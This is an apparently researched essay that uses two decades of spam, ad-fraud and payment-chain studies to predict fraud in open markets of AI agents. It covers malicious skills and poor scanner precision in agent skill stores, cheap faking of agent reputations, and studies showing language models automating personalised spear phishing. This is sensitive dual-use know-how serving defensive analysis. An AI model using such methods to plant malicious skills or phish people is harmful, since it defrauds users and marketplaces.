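# What two decades of automated fraud predict about open markets of AI agents

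## Agent marketplaces and the economics of automated fraud

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as browsing the web, buying things or running code. An agent marketplace is where people or other agents find agents, add-ons for them or services the agents sell, and often pay on the spot. The marketplace is open if anyone can list on it without prior approval. This makes joining as easy for cheats as for honest developers, and cheats can automate their work with the same tools.

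This problem appeared earlier in email, online advertising and the wider web. The people who run spam filters, ad-fraud detection and bot detection have each spent about twenty years fighting opponents who automate and change their methods when a defence starts to work. Whether their experience carries over to agent markets depends largely on what an attempt at fraud costs, what it brings in, and who pays for a defender's mistakes.

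### Four forms of agent marketplace

The most familiar agent marketplaces are skill stores, which resemble a phone's app store. A skill is a downloadable bundle of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tells an agent how to do a task. For *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills from three stores and the code-hosting site GitHub. The stores' operators differ widely in how much control they exercise. ClawHub hosts its skills itself and reviews uploads. Skills.sh, the largest of the three with 86,800 skills in March 2026, indexes code in other people's GitHub repositories. SkillsDirectory also links to skills hosted elsewhere, but its operators moderate submissions and scan them with fixed rules. An operator who only keeps an index does not control the linked code. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that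 an outsider could take over, and 121 listed skills depended on them.

Open registries with payments list whole agents instead of add-ons. The survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) describes agents that advertise, bid for tasks, subcontract parts of the work, collect payment and build a reputation, so one agent may be seller, buyer and reviewer at once. A working example combines ERC-8004, a 2026 Ethereum standard for public registries of agent identities and ratings, with x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web request. More than 170,000 agents had registered by mid-May 2026, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a valid registration file and a live service behind only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX also launched a marketplace in June 2026 where agents hire and pay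 each other, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026).

A shopping agent can use an ordinary online store, with no need for a special market, by working through the pages as a human customer would. OpenAI's Operator was an early example. Only the buyer's side is automated, and the store's owner designed the site for people. To the store, a welcome customer using an agent now looks much like an unwelcome bot.

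Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, contrast this arrangement with a two-sided agentic market, in which the buyer's agent and the seller's agent deal with each other directly. They simulated such a market at Microsoft, with invented customers, Mexican restaurants and contractors. Agents register with a central server and can then search, send messages, propose orders, pay and fetch new messages. Simulated markets are useful for studying fraud because the experimenters decide who cheats, so they know exactly which participants are dishonest, which the operator of a real market never does. But a simulated cheat faces only the costs that the experimenters thought to include.

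### False identities

Ratings and bans attach to accounts, and one person can hold many accounts. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), a paper about peer-to-peer networks, gave that name to the forging of multiple identities by one party. Such networks often guard against a dishonest computer by giving the same job to several computers and comparing the results, which doesn't help if all of them belong to the same person. Twenty good reviews in a marketplace likewise count for more than one because they presumably come from twenty different customers.

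That assumption is hard to check. Two strangers can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two computing puzzles within a time limit. Douceur proved that a cheat with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ρ participants. If the weakest participant uses a cheap laptop, someone with a thousand times its computing power can pass as a thousand participants. If the puzzles go out at different times, there is no limit, because the cheat can solve them one after another on the same machine. Letting members vouch for newcomers does not prevent this either, because if admission requires q members to vouch, a cheat with q identities can admit as many more as they like.

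Douceur concluded that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination. This result doesn't establish how much a fake identity costs, which an operator can partly control.

In whitewashing, the sequential version of the trick, a participant drops an identity with a bad record and starts again under a new one. *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) models the whitewasher as a player who always cheats and changes identity after every interaction. A high enough price for new identities can defeat this strategy. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) points out that cheap identities also hurt honest newcomers, whom everyone else has reason to distrust.

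### When fraud pays

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that ordinary internet users don't need to block every possible attack, contrary to the common view that a determined attacker will find whatever gap remains. Even if there were two million attackers, two billion users would outnumber them a thousand to one, and most people who neglect most precautions escape regular harm. Attackers who want money also need their average gain across all attempts, including failures, to exceed their costs, which include finding victims and turning access into cash.

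For automated fraud it helps to split the gain and the cost into parts. Fraud pays when

N(d·r·m − c) > F

where N is the number of attempts, d is the share that gets past the defences, r is the response rate among those that get past, m is the margin on each success, c is the cost of one attempt and F is the fixed cost of the operation. The product d·r·m is what an average attempt earns.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a fraudster spends $1,000 on set-up and sends 100 million messages at a thousandth of a cent each. One in 10,000 of the messages that arrive produces a victim, and each victim brings in $50.

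| Invented scenario | Net result per attempt | Total profit after fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | $0.00499 | $498,000 |
| Filter stops 99% | $0.00004 | $3,000 |
| Same filter, cost per attempt rises to $0.0001 | −$0.00005 | −$6,000 |
| Same filter, fixed cost rises to $5,000 | $0.00004 | −$1,000 |
| Same filter, margin falls to $5 | −$0.000005 | −$1,500 |

The filter removes more than 99% of the profit, but the fraud continues. To stop it by filtering alone, the defender must push d below (c + F/N)/(r·m), which here means blocking more than 99.6% of messages. If messages then become ten times cheaper and the fraudster sends ten times as many, the requirement rises to 99.96%. It approaches 100% as c approaches zero and N grows. But if c rises enough that the average attempt loses money, sending more messages only increases the loss.

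Raising F is less reliable. In the example, a fraudster facing a $5,000 fixed cost can get back into profit by doubling the number of messages. A fixed cost deters fraud when something caps N or when the fraudster has to pay it repeatedly. Bans can make the cost recur, because a banned fraudster needs a new identity to continue (whitewashing). If a new identity costs $10 and lasts for 1,000 attempts before the operator bans it, it adds one cent to the cost of each attempt, far more than the messages cost. If identities are free, a ban adds almost nothing to the fraudster's costs.

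Cutting m can work even when attempts are cheap and most of them get through. Herley's example is stolen bank passwords. Thieves can collect passwords in bulk, but banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them. A thief therefore needs "money mules", who accept the reversible transfer and send the money on irreversibly. Each mule can be used only once or twice, and the supply of mules limits the business. Anecdotal accounts put the asking price for stolen credentials at fractions of a penny on the dollar.

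Herley argues that c is never quite zero in practice, because otherwise spam would have crowded out all other traffic; cost is the main limit on attackers. He calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the total cost. Bulk phishing is scalable, but a message that draws on research into one particular victim is not, because someone has to do the research. Herley counted most types of attack as non-scalable. That classification depends on what software can do, though, and an agent that researches a target and writes to them for a few cents makes some of those attacks more scalable. Cheating is already very cheap in some agent markets. On the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied, the median cost of faking or wrecking an agent's reputation ran from about a quarter of a cent to five and a half cents.

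### Why most alarms can be false

If filters have to be nearly perfect, the obvious response is to make them stricter. Honest participants pay for that. Two measures describe a detector: recall, the share of fraudulent items that it catches, and precision, the share of flagged items that are in fact fraudulent. Precision depends on how common fraud is:

precision = b·R / (b·R + (1 − b)·f)

Here b is the share of all items that are fraudulent, R is recall, and f is the share of honest items that the detector flags.

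In a hypothetical market with 10,000 listings, 1% are fraudulent. A detector with 95% recall catches 95 of the 100 fraudulent listings. If it also flags 2% of the 9,900 honest ones, it produces 198 false positives, and about 32% of its 293 flags are correct. Perfect recall would raise that share only to 34%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.2% while keeping recall at 95% would raise it to 83%.

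Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works through the same problem for systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector never missed an intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to ignore them.

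Today's scanners for malicious skills have far higher error rates than those. In a test reported in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's Skill Scanner flagged 73 of 80 malicious skills and 33 of 60 benign ones. So 69% of its flags were correct, but only because more than half of the test skills were malicious. In a store where 1% of skills were malicious, the same detection and false-positive rates would make fewer than 2% of its flags correct.

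Lowering a detector's sensitivity does not fix its low precision. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested detectors on skills from sources held back from training. A simple classifier based on word frequencies caught 95.6% of malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of benign ones. One configuration of the Cisco scanner flagged just 1.1% of benign skills but caught only 2.5% of malicious ones. If 1% of all skills were malicious, only around 2% of the skills flagged by either detector would be malicious.

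In live stores, scanners flagged 46.8% of the skills on ClawHub as suspicious, compared with 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. When Holzbauer and colleagues compared 2,887 flagged cases with the software projects around them, only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. They treat the score as an aid to sorting alerts, and the check can't prove that a skill is safe, since a patient fraudster could build a plausible project around a malicious one. Even so, it is unlikely that nearly half of ClawHub's skills were malicious.

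Rarity can also work against the fraudster. A fraudster whose attack takes effort per victim has to guess who will fall for it. Herley calculates that if one person in 10,000 is a profitable target and the fraudster needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the fraudster must find traits about 500 times more common among profitable targets than among everyone else. When automation lets each attempt take almost no effort or money, the fraudster no longer needs to choose targets. Automation therefore removes the difficulty that rarity creates for the fraudster, but not the one it creates for the defender.

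### From past cases to predictions

A past case of automated fraud supports a prediction about agent markets to the extent that the same mechanism, meaning a cause that produces its effect whenever certain conditions hold, has its conditions met there. For example, when each attempt costs almost nothing, fraudsters can make so many that some get past even a good filter. This applies to both spam emails and malicious skills listed in a store, though the two have little in common on the surface. Surface similarity is weak evidence that a lesson transfers, even when it is as close as that between a shopping bot and an ad-clicking bot.

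*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) sets out conditions under which reputation fails to keep service providers honest. In its model, a provider with a good name can go on working honestly, or cheat once, take the money and start again from a worse position. The problem arises in any market, with or without AI, where reputation brings in future business, a single act of cheating can pay well and the cheat can easily replace the lost identity. The model does not measure how often agents cheat, but investigators can check for these conditions before applying a lesson from an older market.

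The same test can rule a lesson out. Suppose a past fraud collapsed because all its payments ran through a few banks that stopped cooperating. Its collapse supports a prediction about an agent market whose payments also run through a few companies that can refuse them, but it is weak evidence about a market where buyers pay sellers directly in cryptocurrency.

Three questions help to identify the mechanism in any case. The first is what the fraud cost to run and what it earned. The answers fill in the profit condition and show which term a defence changed. The second is what detection could and could not do. Recall means little without the number of honest people caught by mistake and how quickly the fraudsters adapted. The third is what the platform gained or lost by enforcing its own rules. A marketplace may collect the same fee on a fraudulent sale as on an honest one. It pays for reviewers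 and loses the honest sellers it wrongly bans, while buyers bear much of the harm from fraud. An operator may therefore be able to stop a fraud but find it cheaper to leave it alone.

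## Email spam filters against adaptive spammers

Email is open in the same way as an open agent marketplace, because anyone can set up a mail server and write to anyone else without prior approval. Early filters judged each message by its words. Once spammers learned to choose words that would get past the filters, mail providers gave more weight to who sent the message, and some researchers proposed charging for every message instead.

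### Filtering by words

Early filters followed hand-written rules, which users had to revise as spam changed. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) instead trained a filter on mail that people had already sorted. The method, naive Bayes, estimates how much more often each word appears in junk than in legitimate mail and multiplies these ratios. It is called naive because it treats the words as independent evidence, though words such as "free" and "money" tend to occur together. Sahami and colleagues thought losing a real message was far worse than reading a junk one, so their filter blocked a message only if the estimated probability that it was junk exceeded 99.9%.

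Over one week of a single user's mail, the filter caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly blocked 3 of 177 legitimate ones. Two of the three were news stories, and the third was spam that someone had forwarded. In a test on stored mail, a filter that used words alone had 94.3% recall and 97.1% precision. Adding about 35 typical phrases barely helped, but also adding about 20 other features, such as the type of address the sender used and the hour of arrival, raised recall to 98.3% and precision to 100%.

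Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, set out a simpler version. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that a message containing each word is spam, the combined probability is

P = p₁p₂…pₙ / (p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ))

In Graham's own mail, a message containing the word "sex" had a 0.97 probability of being spam, and one containing "sexy" had a 0.99 probability. These are easier to combine as odds, which multiply. The odds are about 32 to 1 for "sex" and 99 to 1 for "sexy", or about 3,200 to 1 for both together. The odds for innocent words multiply in the same way. "Perl", a programming language, had a probability of 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99.

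| Words in the message | Odds of spam | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| "sex" | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| "sex", "sexy" | 3,200 to 1 | 99.97% |
| The same, plus one word like "Perl" | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| The same, plus two words like "Perl" | 1 to 3 | 25% |

Graham's filter blocked messages above 90%, so two innocent words would have been enough to get this one delivered. Another spam had already got through by accident because it mentioned several programming languages and the name of one of Graham's friends. The filter of a user with other interests would probably have blocked it, which is why Graham wanted every user to train a personal filter. On Graham's own mail, the method missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and had no false positives.

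Graham also expected filters to reduce spammers' income, because a message bland enough to pass would sell very little. In the profit condition, a word filter therefore lowers the response rate r as well as the delivered share d. The response rate was already at best 15 per million, so a further drop could make many spammers unprofitable.

### Padding and retraining

Spammers soon began adding innocent words to their messages. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words it took to get spam past a filter. They had too few labelled messages per person to train personal filters, so they trained two shared ones on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes. The other used maximum entropy, which sets the word weights jointly to separate spam from legitimate mail, and missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody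 was attacking it. The table gives the number of added words that got half of the blocked spam through.

| What the spammer could do | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess which words look innocent | 112 | 149 |
| Send 3,000 to 4,300 test messages first | 59 | 20 |
| Send 62,000 to 69,000 test messages first | 29 | 9 |

The more accurate filter was thus much easier to beat for a spammer who could test messages against it. Filters set to flag fewer legitimate messages were also more vulnerable. Adding random dictionary words backfired, probably because so many spammers had already used them that the filters counted them as signs of spam.

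Test messages are a fixed cost, F in the profit condition. Lowd and Meek judged that sending 100,000 would be reasonable for a spammer trying to get 10 million messages past a filter, but that 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Spammers therefore have more reason to study a filter shared by millions of people than one of Graham's personal filters.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. Padding previously blocked spam with words got between 63% and nearly all of it past the two filters they tested. After they retrained the filters on examples of the padded spam, both blocked almost exactly as much as before the attack. Retraining works only while the provider can collect labelled examples faster than spammers can find new words.

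Retraining on padded spam can also harm honest senders, because the filter starts to associate ordinary words with spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed an experiment in which such retraining made a filter more likely to mark any message as spam, which increased false positives.

### The filter and the spammer as players in a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues had tried to anticipate this cycle by building the spammer's likely response into the filter. They modeled the contest as a game. In one version, the spammer gains 20 units for each spam delivered and loses one for each word added, so padding is worthwhile up to about 20 words. The filter gains one unit for each correct decision, loses one for each missed spam, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message blocked, depending on the experiment.

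The spammer looks for the easiest change that will get a message past an ordinary naive Bayes filter. When a message looks innocent, the improved filter identifies the spam messages that a spammer would have altered into exactly that text, and counts their probability as evidence of spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 spams before padding and all 481 after. The improved filter missed 93 of the padded spams and blocked no legitimate mail. At the highest penalty, it missed 164. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the improved filter missed between 164 and 229 spams, while the ordinary filter missed more than 400.

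These results assume that each side knows the other's costs, and that the spammer believes the filter is an ordinary one. A real filter would have to guess the spammer's costs. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides play repeatedly, the filter's score swung between two values for as long as the game ran. The filter came to treat words the spammer overused as suspicious, so the spammer dropped them. After a round without them in spam, the filter treated them as innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them.

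### Judging the sender

Spammers can easily change the wording of their messages, but building a good record for a mail server takes time. A blocklist is a shared list of network addresses that have sent spam, and a receiving server can refuse mail from those addresses without checking its content. *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) reports that by 2004 receiving servers widely blocked mail from spammers' own machines.

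Spammers responded by sending through other people's computers. On a typical day in June 2004, one blocklist, SORBS, listed about 2.6 million open proxies, which are badly configured machines that relay traffic for strangers. Spammers had also begun using viruses to take over home computers. A group of these computers under one controller is called a botnet, and each one gives the spammer a new address with no history of spam. Graham had argued that spammers could get around any barrier except one that judged the message itself. Botnets supported his claim about other barriers, but padding had already weakened his case that content filters were an exception.

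Simple blocklists also blocked mail from honest people who shared a network with a spammer. *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (Liu 2007) described how filtering companies moved to reputation scores that they updated continually from a sender's past mail, which newcomers don't have. One of these companies, CipherTrust, found that about 30% of all mail came from network addresses it had not seen before, and that more than 95% of this mail was malicious. Refusing all of it would stop a lot of spam but would also block legitimate mail, up to 1.5% of all mail. That could be about a tenth of legitimate mail, because CipherTrust also put spam at more than 85% of the total. Friedman and Resnick described this burden on honest newcomers.

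A reputation is of little use if anyone can borrow it, and email's original design lets a sender write any address in the "From" line. Three checks now address this:

- SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks against a key that the domain's owner has published.
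- DMARC requires at least one of these checks to succeed for the domain that the reader sees in the "From" line. It also lets the owner say what should happen to mail that fails.

In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their email. Google's strictest rules apply to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must use SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC policy and let people unsubscribe from marketing email with one click. They must also keep the share of messages reported as spam below 0.3%. Google said that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65%. Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer mailboxes in May 2025. In November 2025 Google began rejecting more of the mail that broke its rules.

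Google's figure measures how many senders adopted the checks, not how much spam disappeared. Authentication lets a bad record attach to a name, but it does not prevent whitewashing, because a spammer can register a new domain and pass all three checks. The limit on complaints puts more direct pressure on a spammer who authenticates properly.

### Charging for each message

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a defense that needed neither lists nor identities. Senders would prove they had spent computing time on each message. In the best-known scheme of this kind, Adam Back's hashcash, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address and the time with one number after another, and runs each combination through a standard scrambling function until the result begins with enough zeros. This search is slow, but the recipient's computer can check the answer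 almost instantly. Someone who sends a few dozen messages a day would hardly notice the delay, while a spammer who sends millions would need many computers. The scheme therefore raises c, the cost of each attempt in the profit condition.

To work out how hard the puzzle would have to be, Laurie and Clayton first assumed that spammers buy their own computers, at about a dollar a day each for hardware, power and connection. Advertisers at the time paid around 0.005 cents per message, so a puzzle that took a few seconds would make spamming unprofitable. But the price could rise if sending became harder. About 3 recipients in 100,000 bought something, so an advertiser with a margin of $33 per sale could afford 0.1 cents per message, and a mortgage lead was worth $50. To make spam unprofitable at 0.1 cents, each machine would have to be limited to 2,000 messages per day, or one puzzle every 43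 seconds.

They then assumed, more realistically, that spammers steal their computing power. With a million hijacked machines, getting spam down to 1% of legitimate mail would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds. Legitimate users sent an average of about 60 messages per machine per day, so the limit meant to stop spammers was only about four times normal use.

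Some legitimate users send far more mail than average. Records from a large British internet provider showed that the daily limits would stop between 0.6% and 1.6% of customers from sending all their normal mail. Many people switch their computers on only to write a few messages, whereas a hijacked machine can work through the night. With hourly limits, the scheme would delay between 5% and 13% of legitimate senders. The underlying problem is that the owner of a hijacked machine bears the cost of the puzzles, so raising c affects the spammer much less than it appears to.

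Five years later, Shostack + Friends Blog's *Will Proof-of-Work Die a Green Death?* (2009) still reported no known full refutation. Most of the replies that did appear no longer required the same amount of computation from every sender. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed requiring it only for mail that a filter had already flagged as suspicious. Adam Back answered that hashcash in its then-current form reduced false positives and did not require every message to carry a stamp, partly because a scheme with few participants cannot reject everyone else's mail.

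Liu made the difficulty of the puzzle depend on the sender's reputation. New senders and those recently caught spamming would face a hard puzzle, and everyone else an easy one. In a simulation where the filter recognised 99% of spam and mistook 1% of legitimate mail for it, senders spent an average of 349 seconds on each spam message and 52 on each legitimate one. Spam therefore takes longer to send than legitimate mail, which is not the case when everyone faces the same puzzle, but 52 seconds is still more than the 43 that Laurie and Clayton's first calculation would have required of everybody.

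The simulation also assumes a filter so good that it leaves little spam for the puzzle to stop. Laurie and Clayton estimated that the average user received about 80 spams and 45 legitimate messages a day. At those rates, a filter that caught 99% of spam would by itself reduce it to about 2% of the volume of legitimate mail, close to their goal of 1%. The better argument for Liu's scheme is that when the filter misjudges an honest sender, the message is delayed instead of lost. All three replies keep the filter or the reputation system and use the puzzle to reduce the harm from its mistakes.

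### Spam written by language models

A language model can reword the same sales pitch thousands of times in natural prose. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, described a study that ran software for detecting machine-written text on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails. The researchers checked the software's error rate on mail from before the release of ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written. They estimated that in April 2025 models wrote at least 51% of spam but only about 14% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. Spammers seemed to use the models mainly to polish their wording and produce variants of one message.

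The security company Barracuda supplied all of these emails and had already detected them as malicious. The study therefore measures the share of AI-written messages among spam that Barracuda caught. It cannot show whether AI-written messages get past filters more often than other spam.

*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) reports that in earlier laboratory tests, filters built on fixed rules and features, such as keywords or sender reputation, did significantly worse once a language model had rephrased the mail. The paper then tested how well two language models could sort 19,800 variants of 3,300 real emails. The models were good at recognising phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. They had trouble telling spam from wanted mail, which different readers define differently.

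*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, detected phishing with 97.25% accuracy across 381 emails and raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, but a sample this small cannot rule out a false-positive rate of nearly 1%, which would be far too high for a provider that handles billions of messages.

Language models may matter more for what happens after delivery. The same study found that fully automated spear phishing, which tailors each message to its target, fooled 54% of recipients, the same share as messages by human experts. It estimated that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* found that messages based on automated web searches about each person nearly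 tripled the click rate of generic ones. Generic messages did equally well whether people or models wrote them, so the gain came from the research rather than the prose. Clicks don't always lead to losses, but the research that made such attacks hard to scale in Herley's analysis cost very little here.

Spammers also still use older tricks. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.9 million distinct phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026 and found that they routinely contained invisible text, so the text a filter processes differs from what the recipient sees. Other senders leave the message almost empty and put the pitch in an attachment. Nearly two-thirds of the attached PDFs were invoices in a company's name that asked the recipient to call or text. Moving the conversation to a phone puts it out of a mail filter's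 reach, and the share of invoice-themed phishing emails that did this rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025.

### Sender reputation and the large mail providers

People who run their own mail servers often complain that large providers distrust small ones, and that this has pushed email, an open system, into the hands of a few companies. Whatever the cause, email has become more concentrated. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (2021) matched internet domains to the companies handling their mail and found that a few providers held a dominant share, which had grown over the previous four years.

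The cause is harder to establish, because such studies mostly track where a domain receives its mail, while a poor reputation affects the mail it sends. An organisation whose messages go to spam can pay an established company to relay them and still receive mail on its own server. If sender reputation were the whole explanation, more organisations should have moved only their outgoing mail. Many had other reasons to move all of it, since hosted email comes with calendars and office software and saves paying someone to run a server.

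Spam can give large providers an advantage even if nobody distrusts small senders. A company with millions of mailboxes sees new campaigns early and collects the many labelled examples that Lowd and Meek's retraining needs. Liu noted that Gmail and CipherTrust already knew a good deal about who normally wrote to whom. Reputation systems probably did put new servers at a disadvantage, given CipherTrust's figures on unfamiliar addresses, but it is unclear how much of the concentration this explains. A more direct test would be to send identical messages from new independent servers and from established providers, and compare how many reach the inbox.

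The concentration of email among a few providers has in turn made sender rules easier to enforce. Google and Yahoo could set conditions for bulk mail in 2024 without anyone else's agreement, because few businesses can do without customers who use Gmail or Yahoo.

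## The spam business and the banks that processed its payments

Filters and sender checks only make spam harder to deliver. Much of the spam of the 2000s advertised goods, so the people behind it also needed customers, something to ship and a way to take payment. For years outsiders could only guess what the business earned. An IBM security expert claimed that the Storm botnet was making millions of dollars a day.

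### Inside the Storm botnet

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured Storm's earnings by infiltrating it. Infected computers called workers sent the spam. They fetched instructions through other infected computers, called proxies, which relayed messages from a few master servers. Storm automatically turned any infected machine that outside computers could reach into a proxy, so the researchers could run proxies just by infecting eight machines of their own. As instructions passed through these proxies, the researchers replaced the links in some of the spam with links to their own websites.

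One site copied the online pharmacy that Storm advertised, but its checkout button led to an error message, so nobody could enter card details. Another imitated the fake greeting-card page that Storm used to spread its malware, but offered a harmless program. Kanich and colleagues argued that the experiment could only reduce harm, because the workers would otherwise have fetched the same spam from another proxy. They discarded visits from security companies' automated crawlers, which made most of the requests.

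| Stage | Pharmacy spam | Malware spam |
|---|---|---|
| Messages assigned | 347.6 million | 123.8 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 31.2 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 6,548 |
| Tried to buy, or ran the program | 28 | 541 |

Only one pharmacy message in about 12 million led to an attempted purchase. The large mail providers filtered out nearly all of the messages. In the researchers' test accounts, about 7 in 100,000 reached the inbox on Gmail, and none did on Hotmail. But many smaller mail systems seemed to have no effective defence, and together they had many users.

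### What 28 sales were worth

The 28 orders would have come to $2,731.88, or about $98 each. Spammers usually advertised other people's shops for a commission, so suppose they kept half. Kanich and colleagues could not count how many messages reached an inbox, which means that the delivered share d and the response rate r remain unknown separately. The profit condition needs only their product:

d·r·m = (28 / 347.6 million) × $49 ≈ $0.000004

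That is about $4 per million messages. The going rate for hiring someone to send spam was a little under $80 per million. At that price, a spammer would have paid more than $25,000 to earn less than $1,400.

Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway, probably because its operators ran the campaign themselves. The campaign targeted almost the same mix of addresses as the spam that spread Storm's malware, which only the operators had a reason to send. An extra message cost them almost nothing. Their main expense was the fixed cost F, which Kanich and colleagues guessed was about the pay of two or three good programmers. The eight proxies handled roughly 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole campaign may have sold about $7,000 worth of goods a day. If Storm had sent pharmacy spam without a break, sales would have reached about $3.5 million a year, with perhaps half going to the operators.

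A count of 28 is consistent with a true average anywhere between about 19 and 40, but even 40 would put earnings below $6 per million messages. Differences between campaigns matter more than chance, and Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their rate to other spam. Some of the 28 people might not have completed their orders, while others might have bought again. If Storm's margins were typical, though, many spammers could not have afforded much of an increase in their costs.

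### Domains, hosts and banks

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) looked for the part of the spam business where higher costs would hurt most. By then spammers mostly worked for affiliate programs, which supplied the online shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. The spammers earned 30% to 50% of each sale. In one case, a botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra that linked to a Russian domain. The shop's pages came from a computer in Brazil, the payment went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the package arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

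Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion spam links between August and October 2010. They identified 45 affiliate programs and shop brands selling pharmaceuticals, counterfeit software or replica luxury goods, and tried to buy from them 120 times. Banks authorised 76 of the purchases, and 56 of those went through. Records from the researchers' card issuer showed which bank had handled each payment for the seller.

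| What the seller needed | How concentrated it was | How easily the seller could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | One company registered almost 40% of the advertised domains | About 900 accredited registrars; domains for under $1 in bulk |
| Web hosting | One provider hosted just over 10% of the web servers | Thousands of providers and millions of hijacked computers |
| Merchant bank | Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the advertised goods | Few willing banks; days or weeks to open an account |
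| Supplier of physical goods | 13 suppliers filled the test orders | Other suppliers probably plentiful |

The 95% figure is an extrapolation. Levchenko and colleagues weighted each program by the amount of spam that advertised it and assumed that all of a program's shops used the same bank. Their purchases matched this assumption with only two exceptions. The figure covers only three kinds of goods. It leaves out pornography and gambling, as well as spam that spreads malware, which needs no merchant bank.

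### Why a bank was harder to replace than a domain

When someone pays by card, the money goes from the buyer's bank through a network such as Visa to the seller's bank, known as the merchant bank. If the buyer disputes the charge and the seller has disappeared, the merchant bank has to cover the refund, so it has good reason to check sellers before taking them on. Levchenko and colleagues could not find anyone, even a middleman, who would provide a working merchant account in less than five days.

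*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes the terms that banks and middlemen offered to risky businesses. An ordinary shop might pay less than 2% of its sales in fees, but a high-risk seller could pay 10% or more. The account provider also commonly held back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days in case of disputes. A pharmacy selling $100,000 of pills a day would have between $900,000 and $1.8 million tied up, and could lose all of it after a complaint. The fees reduce the margin m, and each lost account adds to F, as does each lost domain, though a domain adds only about a dollar.

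Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American banks refuse certain card payments to the merchant banks that served spammers. Defenders could keep a list of these merchant banks up to date with a modest number of test purchases, and they could add a new bank faster than a seller could open an account there. The researchers placed more orders over the next four months and found that several large programs had changed banks, but only one new bank had appeared.

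### When brand owners complained

Pressure then fell on the merchant banks instead. In June 2011 Visa classed online pharmacies as high-risk and announced larger fines for banks that broke its rules. Brand owners also began making test purchases of counterfeits and sending the evidence to the card networks, which would identify the merchant bank and tell it to deal with the seller or face a fine.

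McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programs for about two years. They attempted 676 purchases, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained records of about 170 complaints. An account named in a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days. The table shows the result of their next attempted purchase from a program after one of its accounts went out of use.

| Next purchase from the same program | No known complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
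|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Never succeeded again | 18% | 21% |

Many sellers lost their bank because of complaints, but these figures suggest that complaints put few additional sellers out of business. The effect differed between trades. Among sellers of counterfeit software, purchases stopped for good after 6 of 16 accounts with complaints and 8 of 44 without. Among pharmacies, they stopped after 4 of 32 with complaints and 26 of 141 without. The comparison is only a rough guide because these groups are small and the brand owners chose whom to pursue. Some purchases may also have failed because the seller recognised a test buyer.

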